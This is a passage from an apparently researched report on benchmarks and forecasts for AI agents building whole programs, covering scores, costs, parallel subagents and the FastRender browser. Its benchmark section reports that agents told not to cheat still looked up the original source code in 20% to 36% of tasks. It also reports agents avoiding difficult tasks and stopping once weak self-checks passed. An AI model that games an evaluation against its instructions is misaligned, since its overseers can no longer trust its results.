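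Each of thirteen models attempted every task four times. Claude Opus 5 solved 67.7% of tasks, Claude Fable 5 65.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 61.2%. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored lowest, at 11.7%. Claude Opus 4.6, released a few versions before Opus 5, solved 22.6%, a third as many as Opus 5.

Earlier benchmarks of this kind had reported success rates near zero, and Ding and colleagues suspected that faulty tasks were partly responsible. A test may require something the specification never mentions, or reject a correct program because it is organised differently from the original. One such fault is enough to make a task impossible, and a task that covers a whole program can contain many. The researchers had agents attempt the tasks, classified each failure as a model error or a task fault, and repaired the faults. In a final check of 744 attempts, a judge model still attributed at least one failure to the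 task in 3.9% of them. Removing those failures would have changed the result of only 2.2% of attempts. The judge was Claude Opus 5, one of the models under test, and the researchers do not treat its verdicts as definitive.

*Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a product requirements document, which describes what the software should do, and a list of the exact names and commands the tests will use. The agent has two hours and never sees the tests. GPT-6 Astra solved 15 of the 17 tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 14. Those are the highest success rates of any of these benchmarks, but they are imprecise because there were only 17 tasks, with one run each. The first 11 tasks also come from well-known projects that the researchers chose because models had very likely seen them in training.

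The success rate in Zero2Repo depends heavily on the requirement that a program pass every hidden test. The 18 combinations of model and harness made 306 attempts, of which 134, or 44%, succeeded. Another 95 passed at least 90% of the tests, so a 90% pass mark would have raised the success rate to 75%. But 51 attempts would have failed at any pass mark because they never received a complete test result, for reasons such as running out of time or never submitting a program.

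### Whether success falls as programs grow

Comparing large and small programs within one benchmark shows the effect of size better than comparing benchmarks does. *Large-Scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives* (Jin, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such comparison, LEGO-REPO, in which 13 models rebuilt 522 Python packages whose source files had been removed. Each new version was scored by the tests that the package's own developers had written.

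Unlike the benchmarks above, LEGO-REPO gives partial credit. Some tests pass even when the package is empty, so the score subtracts that number from both the agent's total and the original package's total, then divides the first result by the second. If an empty package passes 20 tests, the original passes 500, and the agent's version passes 260, the score is (260 − 20)/(500 − 20) = 0.5.

Jin and colleagues sorted the packages into five bands. The table gives each band's scores and average number of modules (Python source files).

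| | 6 modules | 19 modules | 32 modules | 71 modules | 119 modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 models | 0.393 | 0.236 | 0.146 | 0.086 | 0.038 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 0.525 | 0.382 | 0.274 | 0.206 | 0.129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.465 | 0.294 | 0.199 | 0.107 | 0.042 |
| GPT-5.6-terra with a component library | 0.686 | 0.583 | 0.483 | 0.409 | 0.338 |

With about 20 times as many modules, the average score is a tenth as high. Scores fell about as steeply with other harnesses, including the commercial product Claude Code, so the researchers' own harness is unlikely to be the cause. The fall is still much gentler than it would be if every test needed every module to be right, in which case an average of 0.393 at 6 modules would imply practically zero at 119.

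The harder bands contain packages that are more thoroughly tested as well as larger, and probably older and more intricate too. This is because the researchers rank each package by 2 log₁₀(m) + log₁₀(c), where m is its number of modules and c is the number of tests the original passes. A package with 10 modules and 1,000 tests scores 5 and falls in the middle band, while one with 30 modules and 100 tests scores 4.95 and falls in the band below.

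The low averages also hide many complete failures. Averaged over the models, 61% of tasks scored zero. If a central module in a Python package fails to load, every test that depends on it can fail, and a large package gives an agent more chances to make that mistake. Part of the fall may therefore come from a few broken connections in programs whose pieces mostly work. Those would be easier to fix than a general inability to write large programs, though the package would be unusable in either case.

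The last row of the table supports the idea that large packages are hard partly because the agent has to write everything itself. In that row, the agent could draw on a library of 1,424 tested components and adapt them. Its score fell by half from the smallest band to the largest, compared with three-quarters without the library. Some of that advantage came from components taken from the same repository that the agent was rebuilding. With those excluded, the score for the largest packages was 0.221, still well above the 0.129 that the same model scored without the library.

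*Evaluating LLM-Based 0-to-1 Software Generation in End-to-End CLI Tool Scenarios* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern for command-line tools, with scores that fell and then partly recovered as the tools got larger. Seven models had to build 94 tools from their documentation, help text and example commands. A tool's score is the share of test commands that had the right effect on files and printed the right information, as judged by another model. The average score was 32.7% for tools of up to 1,500 lines, 25.1% for those between 1,500 and 4,000 lines, and 28.9% for the larger ones, which averaged about 18,500 lines.

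Hu and colleagues suggest that better documentation explains the recovery. The introductory guides of the large tools were 2.6 times as long as those of the small ones, so agents had more precise instructions. The researchers did not test this explanation, for example by shortening the large tools' guides. The recovery itself is also uncertain, because it is less than four percentage points and the middle group had only 21 tools.

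The score fell little from the smallest group to the largest, although the average tool in the largest group was 29 times longer. One likely reason is that the tests exercised the documented commands, while LEGO-REPO used the developers' own tests, which can check code deep inside a package. A tool may have thousands of lines that its ordinary commands seldom use, and an agent can leave those out without losing many points.

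E2E-SWE found no strong relationship between program length and success, but it measured the length of the code the agents wrote, which was usually much shorter than the original. In ProgramBench, the better solutions were also shorter, with a median of 1,173 lines compared with 3,068 for the programs they copied. Lines of code are therefore a poor measure of a job's size, and a throughput forecast that counts them may overestimate how much an agent needs to write.

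The evidence suggests that agents really do perform worse on larger programs. MirrorCode, ProgramBench and LEGO-REPO all found this decline, despite using different programs and scoring rules. Its steepness depends on how much of the program the tests cover and how much the agent can reuse. None of these benchmarks varied size while holding other factors fixed, and their typical programs are far smaller than the 100-person-year projects in the large-project forecasts.

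### Why the scores disagree

| Benchmark | What the agent works from | What counts | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCode | Running copy, documentation, two-thirds of the tests | Every test passed | 56% at launch (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| ProgramBench | Running copy, documentation | Every test passed | 0% at launch (nine models) |
| E2E-SWE | Written specification | Every test passed | 67.7% (Claude Opus 5) |
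| Zero2Repo | Requirements, list of interfaces | Every test passed | 15 of 17 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| LEGO-REPO | Public interface, developers' tests | Share of tests passed | 0.318 without the library (GPT-5.6-terra) |
| Command-line study | Documentation, help text, examples | Share of commands correct | 43.8% (Kimi-k2.5) |

Newer models explain only part of the gap between 0% and 67.7%. Opus 4.6 scored 0% on ProgramBench and 22.6% on E2E-SWE. The original programs in the two benchmarks are similar in length, both harnesses are simple, and the model took a similar number of steps, about 260 in one and 220 in the other.

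The number of tests is an obvious possible explanation, because a program with more tests has more ways to fail. Suppose a model's program has a 99% chance of passing each test, independently of the others. It would have a 68% chance of passing all 38 tests of a typical E2E-SWE task, but only a 0.04% chance of passing all 770 tests of a typical ProgramBench task. Real failures cluster, so the gap would be smaller in practice.

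But strict scoring can't explain ProgramBench's launch results, since Opus 4.6 passed at least 95% of the tests on only 2.5% of programs. A better explanation is how much behaviour each benchmark covers. ProgramBench's test writers tried to exercise every part of the original program, and the agent had to discover that behaviour by experiment. In E2E-SWE, engineers chose the important functions, left out anything they couldn't test or thought trivial, and wrote down everything that remained. An E2E-SWE task based on a 7,400-line program may therefore require much less than the whole program.

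Opus 4.7 had a running copy of the target program and its documentation in both MirrorCode and ProgramBench, yet it spent $251 on gotree in MirrorCode and an average of $3.81 on each program in ProgramBench. ProgramBench's limits of six hours and 1,000 steps don't explain the difference, because agents submitted their work voluntarily in 98% of runs, as if they considered it finished. GPT-5.4 made an average of 16 calls per program and wrote nearly all of its code in one step.

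A budget seems to help agents more when they also have a reliable signal of what is still wrong. MirrorCode's agents could run the visible tests and see that their work was unfinished. ProgramBench's agents could have made tests by comparing their program with the original, but they had to decide to do so and to keep going. In LEGO-REPO, up to five rounds of feedback per module raised GPT-5.6-terra's score from 0.217 to 0.318.

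Scores also depend on the harness. In the command-line study, Kimi-k2.5 scored 51% in one harness and 36% in another. In Zero2Repo, GPT-6 Astra solved 15 tasks in one harness and 12 in another, and Opus 5.5 solved 14 and 11, though some of the difference could be chance, since each task had a single run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came last in the command-line study, at 11%, largely because it often submitted programs without trying to compile them. An instruction to check the build first might have raised that score considerably without any change to the model.

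Claude Opus 5's results differ the most between the two benchmarks. It leads E2E-SWE with 67.7%, although that benchmark gives no credit for near-misses, but averages only 0.237 on LEGO-REPO, which gives partial credit. Package size can't be the main reason, because the model scores only 0.465 on LEGO-REPO's smallest packages. LEGO-REPO uses tests that developers wrote to maintain one particular codebase, and Ding and colleagues point out that such tests may depend on internal details that a correct replacement has no reason to reproduce. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect requirements that no user would have. A forecaster could use either score to describe the model, and the two would support very different dates.

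### What the benchmarks supply for free

These benchmarks all give the agent an exact specification, which most software projects lack at the start. In MirrorCode and ProgramBench, the specification is the original program. Yang and colleagues compare running it to asking a product manager what a command should output. The program immediately returns the same output every time, but a real product manager may not know the answer, may give a different one next week, or may disagree with the customer.

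E2E-SWE's specifications took a lot of work to write. Engineers wrote the tests before the specification, matched the two assertion by assertion, and then used the failures of real agents to find what they had missed. Ding and colleagues describe this work as the first half of a realistic process, in which a person and a model turn a project's goals into a precise document. They measure only the second half, in which an agent builds what the document specifies.

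Writing exact requirements is difficult even for small changes. Ding and colleagues cite an OpenAI audit of 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that models had repeatedly failed. In 59.4% of them, the tests or the problem description had a serious fault that could cause a correct solution to fail. Each task concerns one issue in an existing program, and specialists had already reviewed them all. A company that commissions a new product from agents would have to settle many more questions, without an original program to check the answers against.

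The original program also guarantees that the task is possible, because somebody has already found a design that works and the benchmark's makers have confirmed that it passes the tests. They also choose programs that are easy to test. The command-line study, for example, left out tools that needed a local server, and ProgramBench discarded tests whose results varied between runs. Such filters usually exclude software that responds to live data, other companies' systems or many users at once.

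In other ways the benchmarks are harder than ordinary work. Programmers normally look things up online and build on existing libraries, which MirrorCode forbids. They can also ask questions, and few customers would mind if an error message were worded slightly differently. Internet access is banned because agents misuse it. When Yang and colleagues allowed it but told agents not to cheat, judges flagged 20% to 36% of tasks for the three stronger models tested, nearly always because the agent had looked up the original program's source code. Looking up the source would be sensible for someone who simply wanted a working copy of an open-source program.

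Some valuable projects come with a finished specification. A bank moving an old program into a modern language has the original to copy, and a team implementing a published file format has the standard and often a set of tests. Gotree is a fair preview of that kind of work. For a product that nobody has built before, these scores apply only once somebody has worked out exactly what it should do.

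## What more running time and more agents buy

Running agents cost about $4 per program in ProgramBench and $251 for gotree in MirrorCode, so agents might succeed on some of the whole programs they failed to build if users paid for more work. A user can use more inference compute on a project by letting one agent run longer, having it attempt the whole project several times and keeping the best result, or dividing the work among agents that run in parallel.

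### Longer runs

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, measured the return on running time with 71 tasks from two benchmarks, AutoLab and EdgeBench. The tasks include speeding up code for graphics chips, writing proofs that a computer can check, and building software repositories. Ten models took part, with four or five on each of ten types of task. At each checkpoint, the researchers recorded the best score the run had reached so far, from 0 to 1. The average scores followed a logistic curve in the logarithm of time:

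q/(1 − q) = e^A × (t/t₀)^κ

- q is a model's predicted average score on one type of task, and q/(1 − q) is its score odds, the share already earned divided by the share still missing.
- t is the running time, and t₀ is the time of the first checkpoint.
- e^A is the score odds at the first checkpoint.
- κ sets how fast the odds grow. Doubling the running time multiplies them by 2^κ.

Suppose that doubling the time multiplies the odds by 1.3, which makes κ about 0.38. Doubling the time then raises a score of 50% to 57%, because the odds go from 1 to 1.3, and 1.3/2.3 is 57%. It raises a score of 90% to 92%, because the odds go from 9 to 11.7, and 11.7/12.7 is 92%. At that rate, an agent that reached 50% in an hour would need about 330 hours to reach 90% and 21 years to reach 99%.

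The factor of 1.3 is only an illustration, but it is not far from the data. Across the ten task types, the average score rose from 38.3% to 44.9% while running time grew 2.5- to 3-fold, which implies a factor of about 1.2 per doubling. These scores give partial credit, so a score of 57% does not mean a 57% chance of a finished program.

To test the formula, Zheng and colleagues fitted it to the first 60% of each AutoLab run and the first 8 hours of each 12-hour EdgeBench run, then predicted the later scores. The typical error was 2.3 points. Assuming that scores would not change gave an error of 3.1 points, so the formula helped, but the scores changed little after the fitted period. An early score alone does not reliably predict later ones. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 started the formal proofs with similar scores, which then diverged.

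### Why a rising average can hide stalled projects

Average scores rose throughout the runs for every type of task. But the share of models still improving on a given task fell from 83% in the first interval to 48% in the last, a drop of 35 percentage points (95% interval: 29.5 to 40.8).

An average score can keep rising while many of the projects in it make no progress. Suppose ten projects each score 40%. In one two-hour period, eight of them gain 5 points each, so the average rises by 4. In a later period, five gain 4 points each, so the average rises by 2 even though half the projects made no progress. Recording each project's best score so far makes this harder to see, because a run that breaks its own program looks the same as one that makes no progress. Since the recorded scores never fall, a single improving run is enough to raise the average, but that doesn't help a customer whose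 project has stalled.

The 35-point drop doesn't show that the models had reached their limits. The first EdgeBench interval, from 2 to 4 hours, doubles the running time, while the last, from 10 to 12 hours, adds only a fifth, so the formula predicts smaller gains in the last interval. Some models also make most of their progress early. On tasks that involved making existing systems faster, three of the four models had achieved at least 91% of their gains by 60% of the time limit.

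Zheng and colleagues used these patterns to design a rule for stopping runs. At each checkpoint, the rule estimates how much the next interval and the whole remaining budget would add to the score, and continues the run if either gain is worth the extra running time. Applied to recorded runs, it saved about a third of the running time and lost 2.4% of the final score on AutoLab and 3.3% on EdgeBench. Stopping every AutoLab run at the same point would have saved a similar amount of time but lost about 10% of the score, so much of the late running time goes to runs that are no longer improving.

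An agent can also stall because of its own conversation history. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, kept agents working for up to 20 hours on three hard ProgramBench programs by asking them to continue whenever they stopped. On delta, a tool for viewing differences between files, one long GPT-6.1 Sol session spent an hour checking only syntax highlighting, the one open item in its notes. Six hours later it still passed only the same tests. New sessions that began with the same code but an empty conversation passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour. New sessions made faster early progress in all six comparisons, but finished clearly ahead only in this one.

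### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time would produce at least one correct program in ten attempts 89% of the time. But the user still has to find a correct program among the ten, and choosing at random brings the success rate back to 20%.

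Earlier research reviewed by Lyu and colleagues found that extra inference compute raises scores when a reliable check can select among the attempts, but not consistently without one. When correct attempts are rare, the check has to reject almost all the wrong ones. Suppose it accepts every correct program and 10% of the wrong ones, and the user keeps the first program it accepts. If 20% of attempts are correct, that program is right 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 71% of the time. If only 1% are correct, it is right 9% of the time. More attempts make it more likely that the check accepts something, but they don't change either percentage. To reach 95% in the second case, the user would need a check that accepts only about one in 1,900 wrong programs.

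Agents' own tests are often weak. Lyu and colleagues examined 17 runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol worked alone on seven hard programs. In every run, the agent stopped right after one of its own checks passed. Many hidden tests were still failing. For a database tool called skeema, the agent's tests had never connected to a database.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but METR's repeated runs of the same task suggest that they often aren't. Repeated attempts therefore help most when failures are partly random and an external test can confirm success, such as a proof checker or a comparison with the original program being copied.

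### Parallel agents

Lyu and colleagues tested whether dividing the work among agents produces better programs. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on 30 random tasks from ProgramBench and 30 from NL2Repo, which gives the agent only a written specification of a Python library. They compared a single agent working alone with one that could delegate work to as many as 20 subagents at once. The subagents had separate conversations but worked on the same files, and the main agent decided how many to start and how to combine their work. Each run ended when the agent declared the program complete, or after four hours.

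| Benchmark and model | Tests passed, one agent | Tests passed, with subagents | Cost, one agent | Cost, with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 | $11.56 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 |

Subagents raised the score by 1 to 5 points and multiplied the cost by 2.6 to 3.8. The costs of the two newer models use GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, so they reflect how many tokens the models used rather than what customers paid. The score gains are uncertain because two identical GPT-5.6 Sol runs on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average, and more than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's gain came from a single task. Using a cheaper model for the subagents scored lower and cost more than using one agent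 alone.

Dividing the work among subagents saved time when the parts were useful separately. NL2Repo's tests check each module by itself, and after five minutes GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of them with subagents and 17% without. ProgramBench's tests run the whole program, so none can pass until an agent has written the file that connects the modules. The main agent wrote that file later when it had subagents to manage than when it worked alone, and the early advantage disappeared on ProgramBench.

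Subagents helped more on hard ProgramBench tasks, partly because they did checks that a single agent skipped. On 16 of these tasks, they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score by 8.8 points and nearly quadrupled the cost. A single agent gained 6.7 points on average, at 50% more cost, when a one-sentence instruction told it to explore the original program first. A few tasks produced much of that gain, since the median was only 1.3 points, compared with 4.9 for subagents. With GPT-6.1 Sol, which works longer before it stops, subagents added only 2.8 points on average. A forecaster who assumed a fixed return on extra agents would have missed this decline.

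The longest runs had mixed results. On delta, GPT-5.6 Sol with subagents finished 16 points ahead of a single agent and was also ahead at equal cost. The single agent had put all 7,728 lines in one file, while the group had spread its code over 22 files, which may have made the group's code easier to change. On solar, a compiler, the group finished 20 points behind. Its main agent had added an error check that rejected valid text that appears in every import line, and the 27 checks it ran afterwards used only one-line programs, which didn't reveal the mistake. The mistake accounts for part of the gap, but most of the tests the group failed had never passed, even before the mistake.

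When agents divide a project, necessary work can go undone, as happened in a run on lua, a programming-language interpreter. The main agent built the interpreter's core and assigned each of the nine standard libraries to a separate subagent. Two of the libraries needed access to a part of the core that no agent had provided, which explains 69 of the 76 tests that the single agent passed and the multi-agent run failed.

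The study doesn't settle Cotra's argument that agents could divide very large projects, because a single agent typically finished these tasks in about an hour or less and had little need to share the work. But it gives reason to doubt throughput forecasts that count twenty agents as twenty times the output of one. The failures on solar and lua came from connections between parts, and larger programs have more of those connections.

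### Price per token and price per task

Falling token prices may not make all this extra work affordable, though forecasters often assume they will. Newer models may use many more tokens, so the price of a token is a poor guide to the cost of a task. If the price per token halves but a model uses ten times as many tokens, the task costs five times as much.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided this problem by multiplying token prices by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year among the models that offered the best value. They estimate that better algorithms account for about 3-fold a year, and cheaper hardware and stronger competition for the rest. The programming estimate is the least certain because it relies on only 19 models.

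Over the same period, the cost of running the leading models on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Existing capabilities get cheaper even as the newest ones cost more, and a forecast of what AI will first be able to build depends on the cost of the newest. When Gundlach and colleagues held spending constant, scores on a test of graduate-level science questions improved only about half as fast. Holding spending constant made much less difference for programming and mathematics.

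In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, based on the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the average price per token, adjusted for quality, fell much more slowly from January 2025 to July 2026.

| Source | What the estimate follows | Annual change in price |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a fixed benchmark score, best-value models | 80% to 90% fall |
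| Epoch AI | Cheapest way to reach a given performance | 92% fall |
| Zhu | Quality-adjusted list price per token, whole market | 40% fall (95% interval: 10% to 59%) |
| Zhu | Quality-adjusted price per completed task | No clear direction |

The last row matters most for software, but it has the weakest data. The August 2026 version of Zhu's paper reported a result for the price per completed task, but the November version withdrew that result. Three versions of the calculation give central estimates ranging from a 38% annual fall to a 120% annual rise, and none rules out a change in the opposite direction. The main problem is that Zhu had only one set of token counts, measured in July or August 2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI found to be the cheapest at some level of performance, so Zhu can't use them to test Epoch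 AI's estimate of a 13-fold fall.

### What agents cost per hour of human work

Ord, whose half-life model described how agents fail on longer tasks, has also questioned whether the work measured by the time-horizon trend is affordable. Over about seven years, the number of parameters in leading models grew 4,000-fold and tokens per task grew about 100,000-fold. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord therefore estimated what agents cost per hour of human-equivalent work. If a model costs $20 to run on a task that takes a person two hours, its hourly cost is $10, however long the model takes.

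He read the costs from a METR chart that plots the length of task each model can complete against the money spent. Every model had a cheapest point, beyond which longer tasks cost more per hour. At that point, the hourly cost ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Models cost much more near the limits of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, while o3 reached $350 at its full horizon of an hour and a half. The models also failed half the time at those lengths, so each success would cost about twice as much, even if checking the work were free and always accurate.

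Ord concludes that practical use will increasingly lag behind METR's trend, because a capability may be too expensive when it first appears. The delay depends on how fast prices fall. If a capability costs ten times too much, it becomes affordable after 12 to 17 months at the rates Gundlach and colleagues found. If the price falls by only 40% a year, it takes four and a half years.

Ord acknowledges that the evidence for rising hourly costs is moderate at best. The chart covers few models and does not show how costs changed with release date. He also suspects that METR's estimated prices for OpenAI's models were several times too high. If so, those models cost much less per hour than a human. Epoch AI's *how persistent is the inference cost burden* supports one part of the argument, which is that newer training methods let models do harder tasks largely by helping them make good use of longer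 outputs.

### The case for much larger budgets

Optimists can point out that most benchmark runs cost far less than a person would. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour, the $5.69 that GPT-5.6 Sol spent on an average ProgramBench task pays for less than three minutes of an engineer's time, far too little for anyone to rebuild a program of several thousand lines. Even if a user spent a hundred times as much on the model, the $569 would pay for less than five hours of an engineer's time.

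A hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings. If each doubling multiplies the score odds by 1.2 to 1.3, a score of 50% would rise to between 77% and 85%. If the cost of a fixed capability keeps falling 5- to 10-fold a year, in two to three years the same work would cost no more than today's small budget. Benchmark scores may therefore understate what a customer willing to spend more could already get, though this calculation extends the curve well beyond the 12 hours that Zheng and colleagues studied.

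Some long runs support this view. On three hard programs where a single agent passed only about half the hidden tests when it stopped on its own, extended GPT-5.6 Sol runs reached a median of 75%, and GPT-6.1 Sol reached 92%. On atlas, another hard program, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped after an hour at 82% but reached 91% when it had to continue for four hours.

All of these agents could compare their program with the original. It is less clear that more checking helps when there is no original. Lyu and colleagues told a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent to check every example in the written specification on four hard NL2Repo tasks, and it scored lower on all four than without the instruction. Subagents raised the score on three of them by 6 to 10 points. A larger budget can therefore still help when agents have only a document to work from, but the user has to know how to use it.

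## From code to a working system

A program that passes every test in a benchmark may still need much more work before other people can use it. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks estimated that a finished, integrated product costs about nine times as much as a program that runs for its author, a figure he got by multiplying two factors of three.

- Turning the program into a product triples the cost. Strangers must be able to run, test, repair and extend it, so the programmer has to handle inputs the author would never have typed, test it thoroughly and write documentation.
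- Turning the program into part of a larger system also triples the cost. It then has to follow exact interfaces, stay within its share of memory and computing time, and work in combination with all the other parts.

Most important software needs both. Brooks based these factors on his own experience, so nine is only a rough guide. At that ratio, the $8 million kernel would cost $72 million, which is still cheap. In a time-horizon forecast, a factor of nine is 3.2 doublings, or about 14 months at a doubling time of 130 days. Agents may reduce the factor, since they write tests and documentation cheaply. But somebody also has to discover what the program lacks, and in several recent projects that was the harder part.

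### FastRender

In January 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, announced that its agents had built a web browser called FastRender. Wilson Lin, a Cursor engineer, said in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents worked for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code in 1,000 files.

At first, the agents coordinated as equals through a shared file, which they locked while claiming a task. They held the locks too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. They also avoided difficult tasks. Cursor then had some agents plan and divide the work, while others completed single tasks without communicating with one another. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), an interview with the engineer, reports a peak of about 2,000 agents running at once.

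The code that Cursor published did not compile. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, the pseudonymous programmer embedding-shapes (2026) reports getting 34 errors, then checking the last 100 saved versions and finding none that compiled cleanly. The project's automatic builds on GitHub, the site that hosted the code, were also failing. Cursor gave no build instructions and did not identify a working version. Embedding-shapes thought a browser should at least compile and display a trivial page, even if it could not rival Chrome.

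Wilson Lin replied on the forum Hacker News that the agents sometimes left the code incomplete, and that it was incomplete when the post appeared. He merged a newer snapshot that fixed the builds. The critic, who posts there as embedding-shape, confirmed that the latest version passed the compiler's checks, but suspected from the names attached to the changes that a person had helped repair it. Lin maintains that the system needed no intervention once it started.

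In a Hacker News thread, Willison argued that the agents had been compiling the code all along and that only the GitHub builds had failed. This doesn't explain the 100 failures, because embedding-shapes had run the compiler's checks separately.

Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, Cursor's fuller account, gives a better explanation. Cursor tolerated errors on purpose. When it had required every change to be correct, one small mistake could stop the whole system, and many agents would get in each other's way trying to fix it. Cursor therefore let agents save code with errors and relied on other agents to repair them soon afterwards. The error rate stayed small and steady, but the code was rarely completely clean. Lin concluded that such a system needs a separate release version that an agent regularly tidies up, which Cursor did not have when it published the code.

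The critics were right about the published code, but FastRender could display real pages. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) describes building it five days after the announcement, using newly added instructions. Google's home page looked mostly correct, except for unstyled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. In the later interview, FastRender loaded pages from GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, which were all usable but a little slow. JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, was off because the agents had disabled their unfinished engine for it. Cursor's chief executive wrote that the browser "kind of works". According to Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, another Cursor engineer told Fortune that he wouldn't delete Chrome for it.

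### How much of it the agents built

The agents used a good deal of existing code in the browser, which Cursor said they had built from scratch. They copied Taffy, a library that calculates two of the main kinds of page layout, into the project and modified it. They used parts of Servo, an open-source browser engine, to read web pages and match style rules. One agent added QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, so that it could keep working while other agents were still writing a new one.

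Lin conceded that the agents could have written some of these parts. He denied that they had merely combined existing libraries, and listed the systems they were developing, including the JavaScript engine, most of the page layout and the display of text. Established browsers also use shared libraries for tasks such as drawing text, so it would be odd to expect a browser to contain no outside code. The borrowed parts still matter to a forecaster, because a million lines that rely on existing engines are weaker evidence about building new systems than a million independent lines would be.

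Lin blames the dependencies on his own instructions, which never specified what the agents had to write themselves. He also blames his instructions for a more serious problem, which was that the first version, a simple browser without JavaScript, had an architecture that could not grow into a full browser. The agents had faithfully followed an incomplete specification for a very long time. In a later run, Cursor banned certain libraries and had the agents split the program into many independent parts. This badly broke the code, but the agents had it working again within days. That is good evidence that agents can repair a large program, though people had to decide that it needed a new structure.

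Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) estimates that people would need roughly 110 person-years to write as much code as FastRender contains. FastRender does much less than that amount of good engineering would normally deliver, so almost nobody would accept it as a 100-person-year project. If code volume were the measure, agents would have finished such a project in January 2026, more than three years before the earliest date that the time-horizon trend gives.

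The company also rated how easy FastRender's code would be to change at 1.3 out of 5, among the worst 5% of the systems it sees. It expects changes to take about four times as long as in a program rated 4. It sells the tool that produced these ratings, and it compared FastRender with code that people mostly wrote for other people to maintain. Agents may cope better with messy code than people do, or may not need to keep it for as long.

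### Tokens per line

Lin's figures give a rough estimate of the tokens used per line of code. "Trillions of tokens" means at least 2 trillion, which works out to 2 million per line for a million lines. But the line count is uncertain. Willison puts it at about 1.6 million, and Software Improvement Group at over 3 million. Using 3 million lines would lower the estimate to about 670,000 tokens per line.

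A screenshot in Willison's interview allows a second estimate. After 46 hours, one machine with about 120 active agents had sent 12.9 billion and received 0.5 billion of what are almost certainly tokens, or about 2.4 million per agent per hour. At that rate, 2,000 agents running for a week would use about 0.8 trillion tokens, so Lin's total may include earlier runs. For 3 million lines of code, that is about 270,000 tokens per line.

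FastRender therefore used roughly 270,000 to 2 million tokens per line, while Carlini's C compiler took about 21,000. The imaginary fleet that wrote a kernel in four and a half minutes used 1,000 tokens per line. At FastRender's rates, it would need between 20 hours and six days.

These figures overstate the difference in compute, because 96% of the tokens in the screenshot were input, and much of that was probably rereading that took little compute. Even so, a throughput forecast would have needed a token allowance hundreds of times larger to predict this project, which still produced an unfinished result.

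### One person and one agent

Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports that the critic, embedding-shapes, then built a browser too, directing a single agent for three days to produce 20,000 lines of Rust, the language FastRender also uses. The program uses no outside Rust libraries, though it relies on the operating system to draw text and images. It displayed Willison's blog with everything in the right place except for one missing picture, and he found the code quite readable.

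| Project | Agents | Time | Lines | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastRender | Up to about 2,000 | About a week | 1 to 3 million | Wrote the instructions and built the harness |
| One-agent browser | 1 | 3 days | 20,000 | Directed the agent throughout |
| Carlini's C compiler | 16 | 2 weeks | 100,000 | Built the tests and harness |

At Software Improvement Group's rate per line, the smaller browser would count as about one person-year of work and FastRender as 110, but the difference in what they displayed on screen was far smaller. The comparison is unfair to FastRender, because its agents were also working on a JavaScript engine and many obscure features of web standards, and Cursor mainly wanted to study how agents cooperate. Still, it shows that line count is a poor measure of what a program can do.

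The comparison can't show whether one agent would have done as well without a person directing it. Someone who knows what a basic browser needs can stop an agent from writing a million unnecessary lines of code, and no measure of compute includes that knowledge.

### The C compiler's last few percent

Carlini's $20,000 compiler came closer to a working system. It could compile Linux 6.9 for three processor families, as well as FFmpeg, the game Doom and the database programs PostgreSQL, SQLite and Redis.

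The compiler's shortcomings fit Brooks's second factor well. An ordinary PC starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the Linux code for that stage has to fit within 32 kilobytes. The compiler could produce correct 16-bit code, but it took up more than 60 kilobytes, so Carlini used GCC for that stage. The compiler also lacked a reliable assembler and linker, the tools that turn its output into a finished program file. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these limitations but did not fully succeed.

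So the compiler could compile some of the world's largest programs but could not replace GCC. Later models may well have closed some of these gaps, as each generation of Claude had done before. But anyone who judged the compiler by its 99% score on most test suites would have expected little work to remain.

### Why passing tests is not the same as working

Each test checks one example of what a program should do, and users will try things that nobody tested. Suppose the tests were a random sample of real use. A program with failure rate f would pass all n of them with probability (1 − f)^n, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/n. Passing 1,000 tests therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. A service that handles a million requests a day could still fail on about 3,000 of them.

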